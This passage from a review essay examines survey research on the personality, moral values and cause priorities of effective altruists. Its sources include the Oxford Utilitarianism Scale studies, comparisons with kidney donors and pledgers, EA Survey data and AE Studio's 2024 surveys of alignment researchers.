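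A sample of 282 could miss a small effect, but a French study makes that less likely. In *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, Carron, Blanc and colleagues (2023) gave a translation of the scale to 552 people, mostly young women. Need for cognition correlated at −0.03 with impartial beneficence and −0.06 with instrumental harm. Pooling the two samples gives a correlation with impartial beneficence of almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. So an organiser who recruited people high in need for cognition would barely change the group's average impartial beneficence.

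The study by Wiech and colleagues seems to contradict this. They found that utilitarian answers correlated with both need for cognition (0.51) and psychoticism, a trait that involves low empathy and aggression (0.58). The two traits were unrelated to each other, and only psychoticism was associated with lower activity in a brain area linked to guilt and empathic concern. The team suggested that some people may reach the utilitarian answer by reasoning and others because they are cold. They had also predicted that people who enjoy thinking would defy their intuitions in dilemmas where the intuitive answer is the utilitarian one, such as telling a lie to spare someone's feelings, but they did not find this. The study had only 16 participants, and the true correlation with need for cognition could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.80, so the larger samples deserve more weight.

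The dual-process account has better defences. Greene's theory is about what happens in the mind during a judgment, while need for cognition is only a general preference. Someone who dislikes puzzles can still stop and count lives when five are at stake. Kahane and colleagues accept that their scale measures people's moral outlook, not the process behind a particular answer, and that other measures of effortful thinking might still be related to it; cognitive reflection is an obvious candidate.

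Another defence is that trolley answers mix a low aversion to harm with a concern for saving more lives. The psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski separated the two by adding dilemmas in which the harm does too little good to justify it. Someone who accepts the harm in every dilemma has a low aversion to harm, while someone who accepts it only when it saves more people is concerned with saving more lives. In their data, need for cognition correlated with the concern for saving more lives, which suggests that hard thinking does play a role in such judgments.

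But someone can want to save the most lives without being impartial. All six people in the footbridge case are strangers to the person deciding, who gives up nothing by pushing, so the case can't show whether that person would value a distant stranger's welfare as much as their own. In the 2015 paper, willingness to sacrifice one person had no link with impartial concern for others, even after the researchers controlled for antisocial traits. Carron and colleagues also cite later work by Körner and others, which found that people who score high on either half of the Oxford scale endorse sacrifices mainly because they give moral rules less weight, and to a lesser extent because they pay more attention to consequences.

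The dual-process account may describe part of how people decide trolley cases, but on balance it is a poor guide to which people care about strangers. Among the general public, sympathy predicts impartial beneficence moderately well, while enjoyment of thinking doesn't predict it at all.

### Replications and criticisms

The French study replicated most of the original results. Impartial beneficence again correlated with empathic concern (0.29), and instrumental harm with psychopathy (0.28). The two subscales correlated with each other at only 0.07.

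*The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* (Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2025) tested 378 Germans in 2019 and 348 after the Covid-19 pandemic. The scale's two halves, impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, were again almost uncorrelated (0.04 and 0.07). Empathic concern correlated with impartial beneficence (0.30 and 0.33), but its negative correlation with instrumental harm was too weak to distinguish from chance. The small correlation between religiosity and impartial beneficence appeared only in the first sample. *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* (Pascual-Soler, Berrios-Riquelme and colleagues, 2025) found the same two dimensions, with similar psychological profiles, among 3,427 people in Spain, Chile and Colombia.

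Results elsewhere are less consistent. In a Turkish validation study, impartial beneficence went with more psychopathy and less empathic concern, and instrumental harm showed the reverse. Carron and colleagues suspect that this reflects cultural differences or the study's reliance on students. A mix-up of the two labels could also produce such a complete reversal, though this is only a guess. Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues examined many more translations in *Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages*, and in some of them the statements did not fall into the expected two groups.

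A further doubt is that the independence of the two halves, the scale's best-known result, may not hold everywhere. For a Chinese version, *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* (2026) reported reliabilities (alpha) of 0.79 for impartial beneficence, 0.86 for instrumental harm and 0.89 for all nine statements together. By the formula for alpha, these figures imply that the two halves correlated at roughly 0.7, about as strongly as among the moral philosophers. The same calculation gives 0.07 for the French data and 0.04 for the first German sample, which match the published correlations. As with the Effective Altruism Interest Scale, a habit of agreeing with statements could have produced some of the Chinese correlation.

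Mihailov (2021), in *Measuring Impartial Beneficence*, argues that the impartial beneficence statements don't identify utilitarians, because Kantian ethics also demands concern for the well-being of all human beings. He may be right, but this hardly matters for predicting concern about extinction, because a Kantian who cares equally about everyone could be just as worried as a utilitarian.

A bigger problem is that the five statements cover different views. Three are about self-sacrifice, one is about favouring people close to us, and one says that failing to help is as wrong as doing harm. These views can change separately. The German average for impartial beneficence fell from 4.33 before the pandemic to 4.09 after it, mostly because people agreed less with the statement about failing to help. The two samples consisted almost entirely of different people, so the fall doesn't prove that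 anyone changed their mind, but it shows that the total score can change for reasons that have little to do with caring about distant strangers.

### Which half matters for existential risk

Impartial beneficence plausibly bears on concern about existential risk, because how bad extinction seems to people depends partly on how much weight they give to strangers, including those who would live centuries from now. Instrumental harm has no such connection, since people can think extinction would be the worst possible event and still refuse to torture anyone to prevent it.

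The direct evidence is limited, however. Kahane's team reported a correlation of 0.14 between impartial beneficence and "concern for future generations", but they measured that concern with a single statement, that it is important to protect the environment because future people will suffer if we don't. People one standard deviation above average on impartial beneficence would score only about 0.16 points above average on this seven-point question. The average answer was 5.9, so even the most concerned people could score only 1.1 points above it.

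The statement also combines a value with a factual claim. Someone who cares about future generations but doubts that environmental damage will hurt them might disagree with it. Political views could therefore explain part of the negative correlation with instrumental harm, since economic and social conservatives scored somewhat higher on that half (0.18 for both). The impartial beneficence statement about treating everyone equally refers to people "on the planet", which leaves out anyone not yet born.

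Nobody in these studies estimated the probability of a catastrophe, so the results do not show whether someone high in impartial beneficence would put the chance of extinction at 1 percent or 20 percent.

Need for cognition, or enjoyment of thinking, may still matter at a later stage. Kahane and colleagues suggest that impartial concern could be an emotional starting point, and that people need further reasoning to reach the explicit aim of doing the most good. If so, need for cognition could predict which people who care about distant strangers become effective altruists, though it would not predict who cares in the first place. Testing this requires comparing effective altruists with equally altruistic people who never joined the movement.

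## Effective altruists, kidney donors and the general public compared

Law and colleagues gave the same long survey to 119 effective altruists (EAs), 65 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, and 176 members of the public. The donors are about as close as researchers can get to a group of people who are as generous as EAs but never joined the movement. If enjoyment of thinking leads some caring people to effective altruism, the EAs should score higher on it than the donors.

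The donors and EAs were imperfectly matched. The donors averaged 53 years old and about two-thirds were women, while the EAs averaged 32 and about two-thirds were men. A few donors could also be EAs, since the only requirement for the donor group was having donated a kidney.

### Recruitment and tasks

The team recruited EAs through the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Peter Singer's Twitter account, and a Slack channel of Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge at least a tenth of their lifetime income to charity. They paid $15 for a completed survey. After removing nonsensical and duplicate answers, they had 206 self-described EAs, of whom they dropped 87 (42 percent) for failing attention checks or sharing an IP address. They recruited the donors through a university laboratory's existing network and dropped one of 66. The advertisements probably attracted some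 people who mainly wanted the money, and the checks may have missed a few of them.

The controls came from Prolific, a website for paid surveys. The team chose them to resemble the two altruistic groups in nationality, gender and age, but not in education. On an 11-point education scale, the EAs averaged 7.9 and the controls 6.9, a gap of half a standard deviation.

Besides the Effective Altruism Interest Scale, participants completed several tasks about helping:

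- They judged eight stories in which someone helps distant strangers instead of a person close to them.
- They made 27 imaginary choices, such as $80 for themselves or $85 for an acquaintance.
- They chose 16 times between a charity that saves lives, such as the Malaria Consortium, and one that improves them, such as the National Caregiving Foundation. The team picked one of the 16 choices at random and donated a real dollar accordingly.

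The team preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. This constrained them very little on reasoning and empathy, because they registered three rival predictions: that EAs would excel at reasoning and donors at empathy, that both groups would excel only at empathy, or that both groups would excel at both. They made specific predictions about moral values, some of which failed.

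### Reasoning and empathy scores

The table shows how far each altruistic group scored above or below the controls, in standard deviations (*d*). Differences smaller than about 0.3 for the EAs and 0.35 for the donors are hard to distinguish from chance.

| Measure | EAs | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Cognitive reflection | 0.52 | −0.40 |
| Heuristics-and-biases problems | 0.52 | 0.42 |
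| Self-rated rationality | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Empathic concern | −0.08 | 0.45 |
| Awareness of own emotions | −0.14 | 0.48 |
| Identifying emotions in written statements | −0.69 | −0.03 |
| Callousness (primary psychopathy) | −0.11 | −0.98 |
| Expansive altruism | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Effectiveness-focus | 1.06 | −0.43 |
| Choosing the life-saving charity | 0.73 | 0.48 |
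| Share of income donated (self-reported) | 1.01 | 0.58 |

The EAs enjoyed effortful thinking more than the controls and solved more problems. In one of the heuristics-and-biases problems, a fair coin has come up heads five times in a row and participants predict the sixth toss (heads and tails are equally likely). A difference of about 0.5 standard deviations means that roughly 70 percent of EAs scored above the controls' average.

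Yet the EAs didn't rate themselves as more logical than the controls did. This makes it less likely that their high scores on need for cognition, which is also self-reported, merely reflect a flattering view of their own minds. But education could explain some of the gap. If schooling and need for cognition correlate at 0.3, for example, the EAs' additional schooling would account for about 0.15 of the 0.54 difference.

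The comparison with the donors is less clear. EAs scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on need for cognition, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They scored much higher on cognitive reflection (0.92) and about the same on the heuristics-and-biases problems (0.10). If EAs reasoned better than other altruists, they should have done better on both sets of problems. Age, gender or having seen the bat-and-ball problem before could explain why they did better on only one. The study therefore offers only modest support for the idea that EAs enjoy thinking more than equally generous people do.

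The donors stood out on empathy, while the EAs were close to the controls on most measures. EAs are therefore neither especially cold nor especially warm. It is surprising that they aren't warmer, because empathic concern predicted interest in effective altruism among the public. The movement may attract warm people through its ideals and detached people through its methods, which would leave the average close to that of the controls.

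The exception was a test in which participants matched 100 written statements to emotions, for instance "I want to punch you" to fear. About three-quarters of the EAs scored below the controls' average. Language may partly explain this. The team required the controls to speak English, and 23 percent of them lived outside the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, compared with 43 percent of the EAs. The length of the test may also have led inattentive participants to make mistakes.

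### Moral values

*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared the same participants' answers to questions about right and wrong across the three groups. As expected, both altruistic groups scored higher than the controls on impartial beneficence, and the EAs scored highest. The EAs also scored 0.96 standard deviations above the controls and 1.18 above the donors on instrumental harm, the acceptance of harming a few people to benefit many, although the movement's founding texts explicitly reject this.

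The EAs' greater acceptance of instrumental harm does not seem to come from callousness, although the two go together among the public. Kahane and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 between accepting instrumental harm and psychopathy, so people 0.96 standard deviations above average on the first should be about 0.29 above average on the second. The EAs scored 0.11 below the controls on the callous side of psychopathy and 0.11 above them on its impulsive side, and neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Many EAs probably accept instrumental harm as part of a theory they find convincing, as utilitarian philosophers do. Law and colleagues add that some may have agreed with the statements to signal that they are consistent consequentialists, and that the survey did not test whether they would act on them.

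The team measured moral expansiveness by asking participants how much moral concern they had for various people, animals and parts of nature. Both altruistic groups expressed more concern than the controls for outsiders, stigmatized people, villains and highly sentient animals. EAs also expressed more concern for less sentient animals, but less for friends and family than either of the other groups. The donors were as concerned about friends and family as the controls were, so having a wide moral circle doesn't have to mean caring less about the people closest to you.

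EAs also gave less weight than the controls to reciprocity (returning favours), deference to authority, heroism and property rights. The donors were close to the controls on all four. Contrary to the team's predictions, the EAs valued fairness less than the controls on two questionnaires, and the donors did so on one of them. Law and colleagues suspect that the questionnaires mix two ideas of fairness, equal shares and rewards in proportion to contribution. People who donate a kidney without asking whether the recipient deserves it may care little about proportional rewards.

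EAs may also simply be more reluctant to endorse moral statements, since they scored below the controls on so many of these values. If so, their high scores on impartial beneficence and expansive altruism may understate the real differences.

The most unexpected result was that group loyalty predicted higher expansive altruism among EAs, donors and controls alike. Among the controls, it also predicted choosing the life-saving charity. The team had predicted that loyal people would be less willing to help strangers, which was mostly right for family loyalty. Among EAs, for example, those who put more weight on family duties scored lower on both expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus.

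Law and colleagues suggest that people may feel loyal to very broad groups, even humanity. A more mundane explanation is that the model held family loyalty and five other values constant, so it compared people who were equally devoted to their families. Among them, those who also feel strong duties to a wider group already have a wider circle of concern. Group loyalty wouldn't help identify likely EAs anyway, because EAs scored no higher on it than the public.

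Impartial beneficence and moral expansiveness were more consistent predictors. In all three groups, people who scored higher on either also scored higher on expansive altruism. These correlations partly reflect similar statements on the scales, although none exceeded 0.52. Among EAs, moral expansiveness also predicted choosing the life-saving charity, but impartial beneficence did not. Neither predicted how much money or time EAs said they gave. These values seem more closely related to whom EAs want to help than to how much they give.

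### Does empathy get in the way?

Psychologists and philosophers have argued for years about whether empathy helps or hinders this kind of altruism. Critics such as the psychologist Paul Bloom point out that people feel more for a single named victim than for a crowd, and more for friends than for strangers. They conclude that anyone who wants to do the most good should rely on reasoning instead. Law, Amormino and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical reasoning versus empathic bias*, replied that empathy and reasoning are compatible. In a later comparison of EAs and donors, Law and colleagues add that empathy often determines whether people give at all, and that its narrow focus may come from people's attention and social attitudes, which can change.

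To test this, the team combined their measures into one empathy score and one reasoning score. The table shows how strongly each score predicted six outcomes. Each coefficient can be read like a correlation, but with the other score held constant. Coefficients smaller than about 0.2 in either direction (0.25 for donors) are hard to distinguish from chance.

| Outcome | EAs: empathy | EAs: reasoning | Donors: empathy | Donors: reasoning | Controls: empathy | Controls: reasoning |
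|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansive altruism | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.33 | −0.06 |
| Giving money to others in imaginary choices | 0.38 | −0.16 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| Approving of help for distant strangers | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.17 | −0.05 | 0.28 |
| Effectiveness-focus | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Choosing the life-saving charity | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
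| Share of income donated | 0.10 | −0.31 | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.25 | −0.20 |

Empathy didn't clearly reduce any of these outcomes in any group. Law and colleagues say it predicted impartial and effective altruism better than reasoning did among the controls, but the table supports this mainly for the impartial part. Controls with more empathy were more willing to make sacrifices for strangers and gave away more, but they were no more focused on effectiveness and no more likely to pick the life-saving charity. When the team entered every scale separately instead of using combined scores, open-minded thinking was the best predictor of that choice among the controls (0.27). So in the general public, empathy seems to affect how much people give, while reasoning seems to have some influence on where they give. This resembles the split between expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus.

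These results are weaker evidence against the critics of empathy than they may seem. The empathy score combined sympathy for others, awareness of one's own feelings and low psychopathy. In his book against empathy, Bloom recommends "rational compassion", and a sympathetic person who isn't callous has much of what he recommends. The critics also worry about how strong feelings affect a decision in the moment, for instance when a donor sees a photograph of one sick child. A questionnaire about a person's usual feelings can't test that, and Law and colleagues agree that experiments are needed.

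The choice of charities is also an imperfect test of how much people focus on effectiveness. The kidney donors scored below the controls on effectiveness-focus, yet chose the life-saving charity more often. Someone who has undergone surgery to save a stranger's life may prefer saving lives to improving them, without comparing costs.

The evidence is weaker for the team's further claim that empathy and reasoning work best together. They ran 21 exploratory tests of whether the effect of one trait depends on the level of the other. Five were significant, while chance alone would produce about one. Empathy mattered more for people who scored low on reasoning in two of the five, and for people who scored high in the other three.

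The last row of the table is puzzling because EAs who scored higher on reasoning reported giving away a smaller share of their income. They also reported volunteering less (−0.42). Law and colleagues suggest that people who reason more may think harder about what else they could do with their money. Alternatively, some of the 119 may not have been EAs or may not have read carefully. On average, the EAs said they spent 24 percent of their time volunteering, which is hard to believe of people with jobs. Careless respondents might report implausibly large donations, do badly on the word problems and choose between charities almost at random. Higher reasoning scores would then go with smaller reported donations and better choices between charities, as they do in the table.

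Careless answers would also help explain why the correlations were generally strongest among EAs, even though range restriction should have made them weaker. This is a guess, but other researchers can test it because the team has published the data, including the excluded answers.

### People who pledged a tenth of their income

An earlier study avoided part of this problem by recruiting people who had made a formal commitment. Wilks, McCurdy and Bloom (2023), in *Who gives?*, surveyed 536 people, most of whom had taken the Giving What We Can pledge or were in a comparison group from the same countries. According to Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity*, the 294 pledgers and 240 controls came from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands.

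In line with the other study, the pledgers scored higher than their controls on need for cognition, moral expansiveness and both dimensions of utilitarianism (impartial beneficence and instrumental harm), so the finding on instrumental harm doesn't depend on one unusual sample. The published paper calls the result for empathy and compassion inconclusive, but the abstract of an earlier version, which appears in EA market testing's *Other data*, reported no difference.

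Unlike the EAs in the other study, the pledgers scored higher on actively open-minded thinking. Chance could explain much of this disagreement. The margin of error around the EAs' difference of 0.10 runs from about −0.14 to 0.33. A study the size of the pledger survey has a good chance of detecting a difference above about 0.25, so neither result would be surprising if the true difference were close to that.

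The samples also differ in commitment, since a lifetime pledge demands far more than calling oneself an EA in a paid survey. Careless respondents would also have pulled the EAs' average towards the controls'. The gap in effectiveness-focus between EAs and the public was 1.06 standard deviations here and about 1.65 in the sample that Caviola's team recruited, which suggests some dilution. But that much dilution would shrink a true difference of 0.16 only to 0.10, so it can't be the main explanation. The questionnaires' wording may matter too, if the pledgers rated the older statements that put religious respondents at a disadvantage.

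Committed EAs probably score slightly higher than the public on open-mindedness, with a smaller gap than for need for cognition. Even if this difference were firmly established, it would not show that EAs judge evidence more fairly, given what the scale measures.

The two studies' results also differed on recognizing emotions. The pledgers were better than their controls at recognizing fear in photographs of faces, whereas the EAs did worse with written statements. Recognizing fear in a photograph doesn't require fluent English, so limited fluency is a more plausible reason for the EAs' low scores than a lack of feeling.

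Pledgers scored lower on maximizing than the controls, although Wilks and colleagues had expected them to be maximizers, like the supporters of effective altruism in Kagan and Fitz's survey. Kara-Yakoubian suggests that pledgers act on principle rather than constantly seeking the best outcome for themselves. A person can compare charities carefully without doing the same for their own purchases.

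The pledger study didn't measure income or social class. Well-paid people can more easily promise a tenth of their income, and they tend to have more schooling, so education may have contributed to the difference in need for cognition here too.

### Joining, giving and extinction

Both studies measured people only after they had joined or pledged, so the traits may have developed afterward, and comparing EAs with organ donors doesn't rule that out. Need for cognition, which was higher in both studies, is still the best candidate for a trait people already had, while acceptance of instrumental harm is easier to pick up from reading and argument.

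The participants also chose to take part, and EAs who volunteer for a long survey full of word problems may enjoy thinking more than those who ignored the advertisement. Enjoyment may have mattered less to the controls, many of whom regularly take surveys for money.

The outcomes also don't directly measure concern about extinction. Law and colleagues found large differences in generosity and moderate ones in reasoning, but they didn't ask anyone how bad extinction would be or how likely it is. The charity task was about saving lives now, and an EA who gives everything to malaria prevention could score as high on every measure of generosity as one who works on AI safety. The moral expansiveness scale covers plants and villains but has no category for people who don't exist yet. The same participants also answered questions about future-oriented thinking, but Law and colleagues left those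 answers for a separate article.

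## Personality and cause priorities inside the effective altruism community

The EA Survey, an online questionnaire that members of the movement fill in every year or two, asks how much priority they would give to AI risk and other causes. In 2018 it also had an optional section on personality, and 1,602 people answered at least some of it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published the results about six years later. The organisers have left the personality questions out of every survey since 2018 for lack of space.

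Global poverty was the most popular single cause in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, but by 2024 members rated AI risk about as highly. The people who favoured AI in 2018 were therefore a smaller group and may have differed from those who favour it now.

### How members compared with other people

Most of the personality questions came from shortened versions of standard questionnaires. Ten pairs of adjectives, such as "anxious, easily upset", measured the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. Neuroticism, one of the five, is a tendency towards negative emotions. The table shows average scores, on a scale from 1 to 7 for the Big Five and from 1 to 5 for the other traits.

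| Trait | Questions | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2 | 5.48 | 1.13 |
| Conscientiousness | 2 | 4.95 | 1.44 |
| Agreeableness | 2 | 4.54 | 1.27 |
| Extraversion | 2 | 3.74 | 1.63 |
| Neuroticism | 2 | 3.12 | 1.53 |
| Need for cognition | 4 | 4.35 | 0.61 |
| Perspective taking | 2 | 3.59 | 0.93 |
| Empathic concern | 2 | 3.54 | 1.04 |
| Personal distress in emergencies | 3 | 2.53 | 0.91 |

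The averages mean little without a comparison group, and good comparison groups were hard to find. For the Big Five, the analysts used data from an online study of musical taste and compared people of the same sex and similar age. Male EAs scored lower on neuroticism than other men, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations among those aged 21 to 40. Many people had expected the opposite because EAs spend so much time thinking about disasters. Male EAs aged 21 to 30 were also slightly more conscientious than their peers (*d* of 0.18).

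EAs scored lower on empathic concern than American undergraduates, the only comparison group for empathy, but the analysts thought this was probably because a large share of EAs are men. EAs were about as likely as other people to want the best option instead of a good enough one. They averaged 3.47 on this measure of maximizing, compared with 3.52 in a study of 335 American adults. Earlier studies had disagreed on this point.

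The most distinctive result was EAs' high need for cognition. They averaged 4.35 out of 5 on four statements, including "The notion of thinking abstractly is appealing to me", well above both an American and a British sample. Those samples were probably the 821 Americans from Mechanical Turk and 476 Britons from Prolific that Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues recruited.

If so, the comparison has several flaws. Men tend to score higher on this scale, and only about 55 percent of the Americans and Britons were men, a smaller share than among the EAs, though the analysts doubted that this could explain such a large gap. The Americans and Britons also rated how characteristic each statement was of them, while EAs rated how much they agreed with it. Finally, the Americans and Britons were paid to respond to 18 statements, whereas the EAs were volunteers, who may again have been unusually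 fond of thinking. The other studies of EAs and pledgers also found higher need for cognition than in the public, so it is fairly certain that EAs score higher, but the 2018 data don't give a reliable estimate of how much higher.

### Turning cause ratings into one score

To find out which traits went with concern for the long term, the analysts first had to turn each person's cause ratings into a single number. Respondents had chosen one of five answers for each cause, from "no resources" to "top priority", which we can score from 1 to 5. The calculation has three steps:

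1. Average the ratings of the four "longtermist" causes: AI risk, biosecurity and pandemics, nuclear security, and other existential risks.
2. Average the ratings of the two "neartermist" causes: global poverty and mental health.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.

If someone gives AI a 5, biosecurity and other existential risks a 4 each, and nuclear security a 3, their longtermist average is 4. If they give global poverty a 3 and mental health a 2, their neartermist average is 2.5. Their final score is the difference, +1.5, and a positive score means they lean longtermist.

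AI makes up only a quarter of the longtermist average, so someone who strongly supports AI safety can still have a low score. A person who rates AI 5 and the other three longtermist causes 2 each has a longtermist average of 2.75. If they gave poverty and mental health the same ratings as the first person, they score only +0.25, although both gave AI the same rating.

A low score is also ambiguous, because it can come from caring less about existential risks or caring more about poverty and mental health. The score measures how much priority people give existential risks, not how likely they think a catastrophe is.

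### Traits and longtermist priorities

People lower in perspective taking leaned slightly more longtermist. The trait was measured with two statements about everyday conflicts, such as trying to imagine how someone would feel before criticizing them. A low score therefore doesn't imply indifference to people in the distant future. It is also compatible with the survey by Caviola's team, in which longtermists scored higher on expansive altruism.

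The analysts gave two different accounts of which results held up. In their summary, they named only perspective taking and reported that the link survived adjustments for sex and age and a correction for multiple comparisons. In the full text, they also listed empathic concern and alternative search, a habit of comparing many options, such as reading the whole menu in a restaurant. All three correlations were negative and weak, and several others disappeared after controlling for age and sex. Perspective taking is the safest to rely on because it appears in both accounts. The summary refers to "these traits" after naming only one, so an earlier draft may have had a longer list.

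To correct for testing many traits, the analysts used the Holm method, which applies the strictest threshold to the smallest *p*-value. With eleven traits, that threshold is 0.05 / 11, or about 0.0045, the next is 0.05 / 10, and so on. In a sample of 1,500, a correlation of only 0.08 would pass even the strictest test. A link that passes is therefore probably real, but it may be too small to matter. One of the analysts later said that few or none of the links between personality and members' donations or priorities were practically important.

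Even the weak link with perspective taking may have another explanation. More involved members gave AI and other long-term causes higher priority in 2018, and the analysts adjusted for age and sex but not involvement. If people low in perspective taking are also more involved, that alone could produce the correlation. Alternatively, people who readily imagine others' feelings may rate mental health highly, which would lower their score even if they care just as much about AI.

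No link is reported between longtermist priorities and either need for cognition or neuroticism. The lack of a reported link with neuroticism is mild evidence that anxiety does not draw members towards causes that deal with catastrophe.

The donation results contain a similar discrepancy for need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking. According to the full text but not the summary, donors who scored higher on this trait gave smaller amounts, even after adjustments for income, age and sex. The study of EAs and kidney donors had a similar result for reasoning scores. Careless responses seemed a plausible explanation there, but they are a less likely one here because respondents were unpaid.

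A member of the community also analysed nearly 1,200 responses from the 2018 data. For each of 11 causes, she compared people who called it the top priority with people who would give it nothing, and tested all of the Big Five. She had predicted that openness would correlate with support for AI safety, but it didn't. Ten of her 55 tests were significant, compared with about three expected by chance, but none would have passed the Holm correction for multiple tests, which required a *p*-value below 0.0009. Her smallest was 0.009. Her method also ignored everyone with moderate views. One of the survey's analysts had earlier used the full range of answers and found mostly null results. The survey had only two questions per trait, so the Big Five scores were probably too unreliable to reveal small effects.

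### What a narrow range of scores could hide

Range restriction is a particular concern for need for cognition. The highest answer was the most common one for each of the four statements, so the questions couldn't distinguish people who enjoy thinking from people who enjoy it even more.

Need for cognition can have the same effect on longtermism among EAs as in the public but a weaker correlation with it, if EAs differ less from one another in need for cognition. Suppose that in both groups each extra point of need for cognition raises the longtermism score by 0.2 points, and that other influences add variation with a standard deviation of 1 point. If need for cognition has a standard deviation of 1 in the public, the correlation there is 0.20. Among EAs the standard deviation is 0.61, so the correlation falls to 0.12.

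With about 1,500 respondents, the analysts would still have detected a correlation of 0.12 among EAs. If the effect were half as large, the correlation would be 0.10 in the public and 0.06 among EAs, and a correlation of 0.06 could easily be non-significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Under these assumptions, range restriction could hide a weak link but probably not a moderate one.

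If some people join because they love thinking and others because they care about the far future, members who score low on one would tend to score high on the other. This could also hide a positive link between the two that exists in the public.

None of this is evidence that need for cognition is linked to longtermism in the public, because the survey could have produced the same null result if there were no link.

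### EAs and alignment researchers in 2024

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* provides more recent personality data. In 2024 AE Studio, a company that works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people want), surveyed about 250 EAs and 125 alignment researchers. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site. The EAs were supposed to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause other than technical alignment, and the researchers were supposed to have grant funding.

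EAs scored higher than the researchers on agreeableness (*d* of about 0.34) and conscientiousness (about 0.30). They also put more moral weight on compassion, although both groups scored high on it. AE Studio reports that the researchers valued liberty more, but the published test statistic would imply almost no difference for samples of 250 and 125.

The lower agreeableness of people who work on AI fits the 2018 finding about perspective taking. But men outnumbered women by about 9 to 1 among the researchers and 2 to 1 among the EAs, and women tend to score higher on agreeableness. If women score 0.4 standard deviations higher, the different share of men in each group would account for about 0.09 of the 0.34 difference in agreeableness. The researchers were also younger. Because the comparison was between occupations, the result may also reflect lower agreeableness among people who enjoy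 technical work, whether or not they worry about extinction.

AE Studio also tested whether alignment researchers' personality and moral values predict their opinions about the field. Its random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, predicted those opinions better than chance. More than 60 percent of the researchers favoured pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and the liberty score was the most useful predictor of that support. This suggests that values influence which policies people support, but not necessarily how likely they think a catastrophe is, because someone who expects a disaster could still oppose a pause on grounds of personal freedom.

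### Why the two surveys disagree

AE Studio found that both EAs and alignment researchers were more neurotic and more extraverted than the general population, and suggested that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to these causes. In the 2018 data, however, male EAs were less neurotic than other men. The 2018 respondents scored lower on agreeableness and extraversion than AE Studio's EAs.

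In a public discussion of why the results differed, AE Studio pointed out that six years had passed and that it had surveyed only active members. The 2018 analysts replied that the movement's age and gender mix had barely changed. They also found that the roughly 250 people in their data who volunteered more than five hours a week were even less neurotic than the 2018 sample as a whole, so being more active doesn't explain the difference.

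Differences between the questionnaires explain more of the gap in agreeableness. The 2018 survey asked whether respondents were "critical, quarrelsome", and many EAs agreed, even though they also called themselves sympathetic and warm. AE Studio's questionnaire had no such reverse-scored item for agreeableness. The company wondered whether EAs had read "critical" as a compliment to their open-mindedness, but answers to the "critical, quarrelsome" item were uncorrelated with those to the two openness items.

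For neuroticism, the choice of comparison group may matter most. AE Studio's figures for the general population appear to come from a sample of Brazilians, while the 2018 analysts compared EAs with people of the same age and sex. The 2018 comparison is better, so the claim that EAs are unusually anxious has little support.

The teams also disagreed about which causes EAs prioritise. The EAs AE Studio surveyed rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, and only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus. The 2018 analysts objected that the most engaged members in their larger surveys favoured AI risk. AE Studio answered that its respondents were highly engaged, and that asking which causes are "promising" differs from asking how to divide resources.

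A simpler explanation is that AE Studio had put people who work on technical alignment into a separate survey. Its EA survey also seems to have attracted many animal advocates. The company promised to donate $40 for each eligible respondent, and nearly half of the 164 EAs for whom it donated chose animal charities. It made no donation for the remaining third of the EA sample, who may not have met the five-hour requirement, although some may just not have picked a charity. AE Studio says its main results did not change when it applied stricter filters.

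### Engagement and beliefs as predictors

The 2024 EA Survey had no personality questions, but its data show which other characteristics are associated with support for AI safety. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, analysed about 1,850 responses. Thirty-five percent of respondents called AI risk a top priority, and 30 percent said the same of global health and poverty. Engagement predicted priorities more strongly than age, gender, ethnicity, student status or year of joining. Highly engaged members would give 39 percent of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, compared with 30 percent among less engaged members.

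Members also gave AI higher priority if they thought that effects on the very long-term future matter most, were comfortable with projects that will probably fail but could do enormous good, accepted a greater risk of having no impact, or expected most future value to come from digital minds. Pedersen and Moss describe these associations as moderate. *EA Survey* had reported that, among respondents to the 2022 survey, the same four beliefs predicted support for longtermist over neartermist causes quite well.

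Accepting risk in charity doesn't seem to reflect a general love of risk. In AE Studio's surveys, fewer than 15 percent of either group had a strongly risk-taking temperament. Members could have learned all four beliefs from the movement's arguments, and people who already favoured AI safety may have adopted them afterwards. People who rated AI highly were also more likely to reject deferring to mainstream experts. That could reflect an independent temperament, or just a view of AI that many experts didn't share.

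## Concern for the far future and judgments about human extinction

EAs who put the far future first may have learned that view from the movement. Surveys of the general public can show how many people hold a similar view without having joined, and what those people are like. Researchers have measured this view mainly by asking people how much worse extinction would be than a lesser disaster, or how strongly they agree with statements about future generations.

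### Extinction compared with near-extinction

The first method comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, used a slightly milder version with these outcomes:

- A: no catastrophe
- B: a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population
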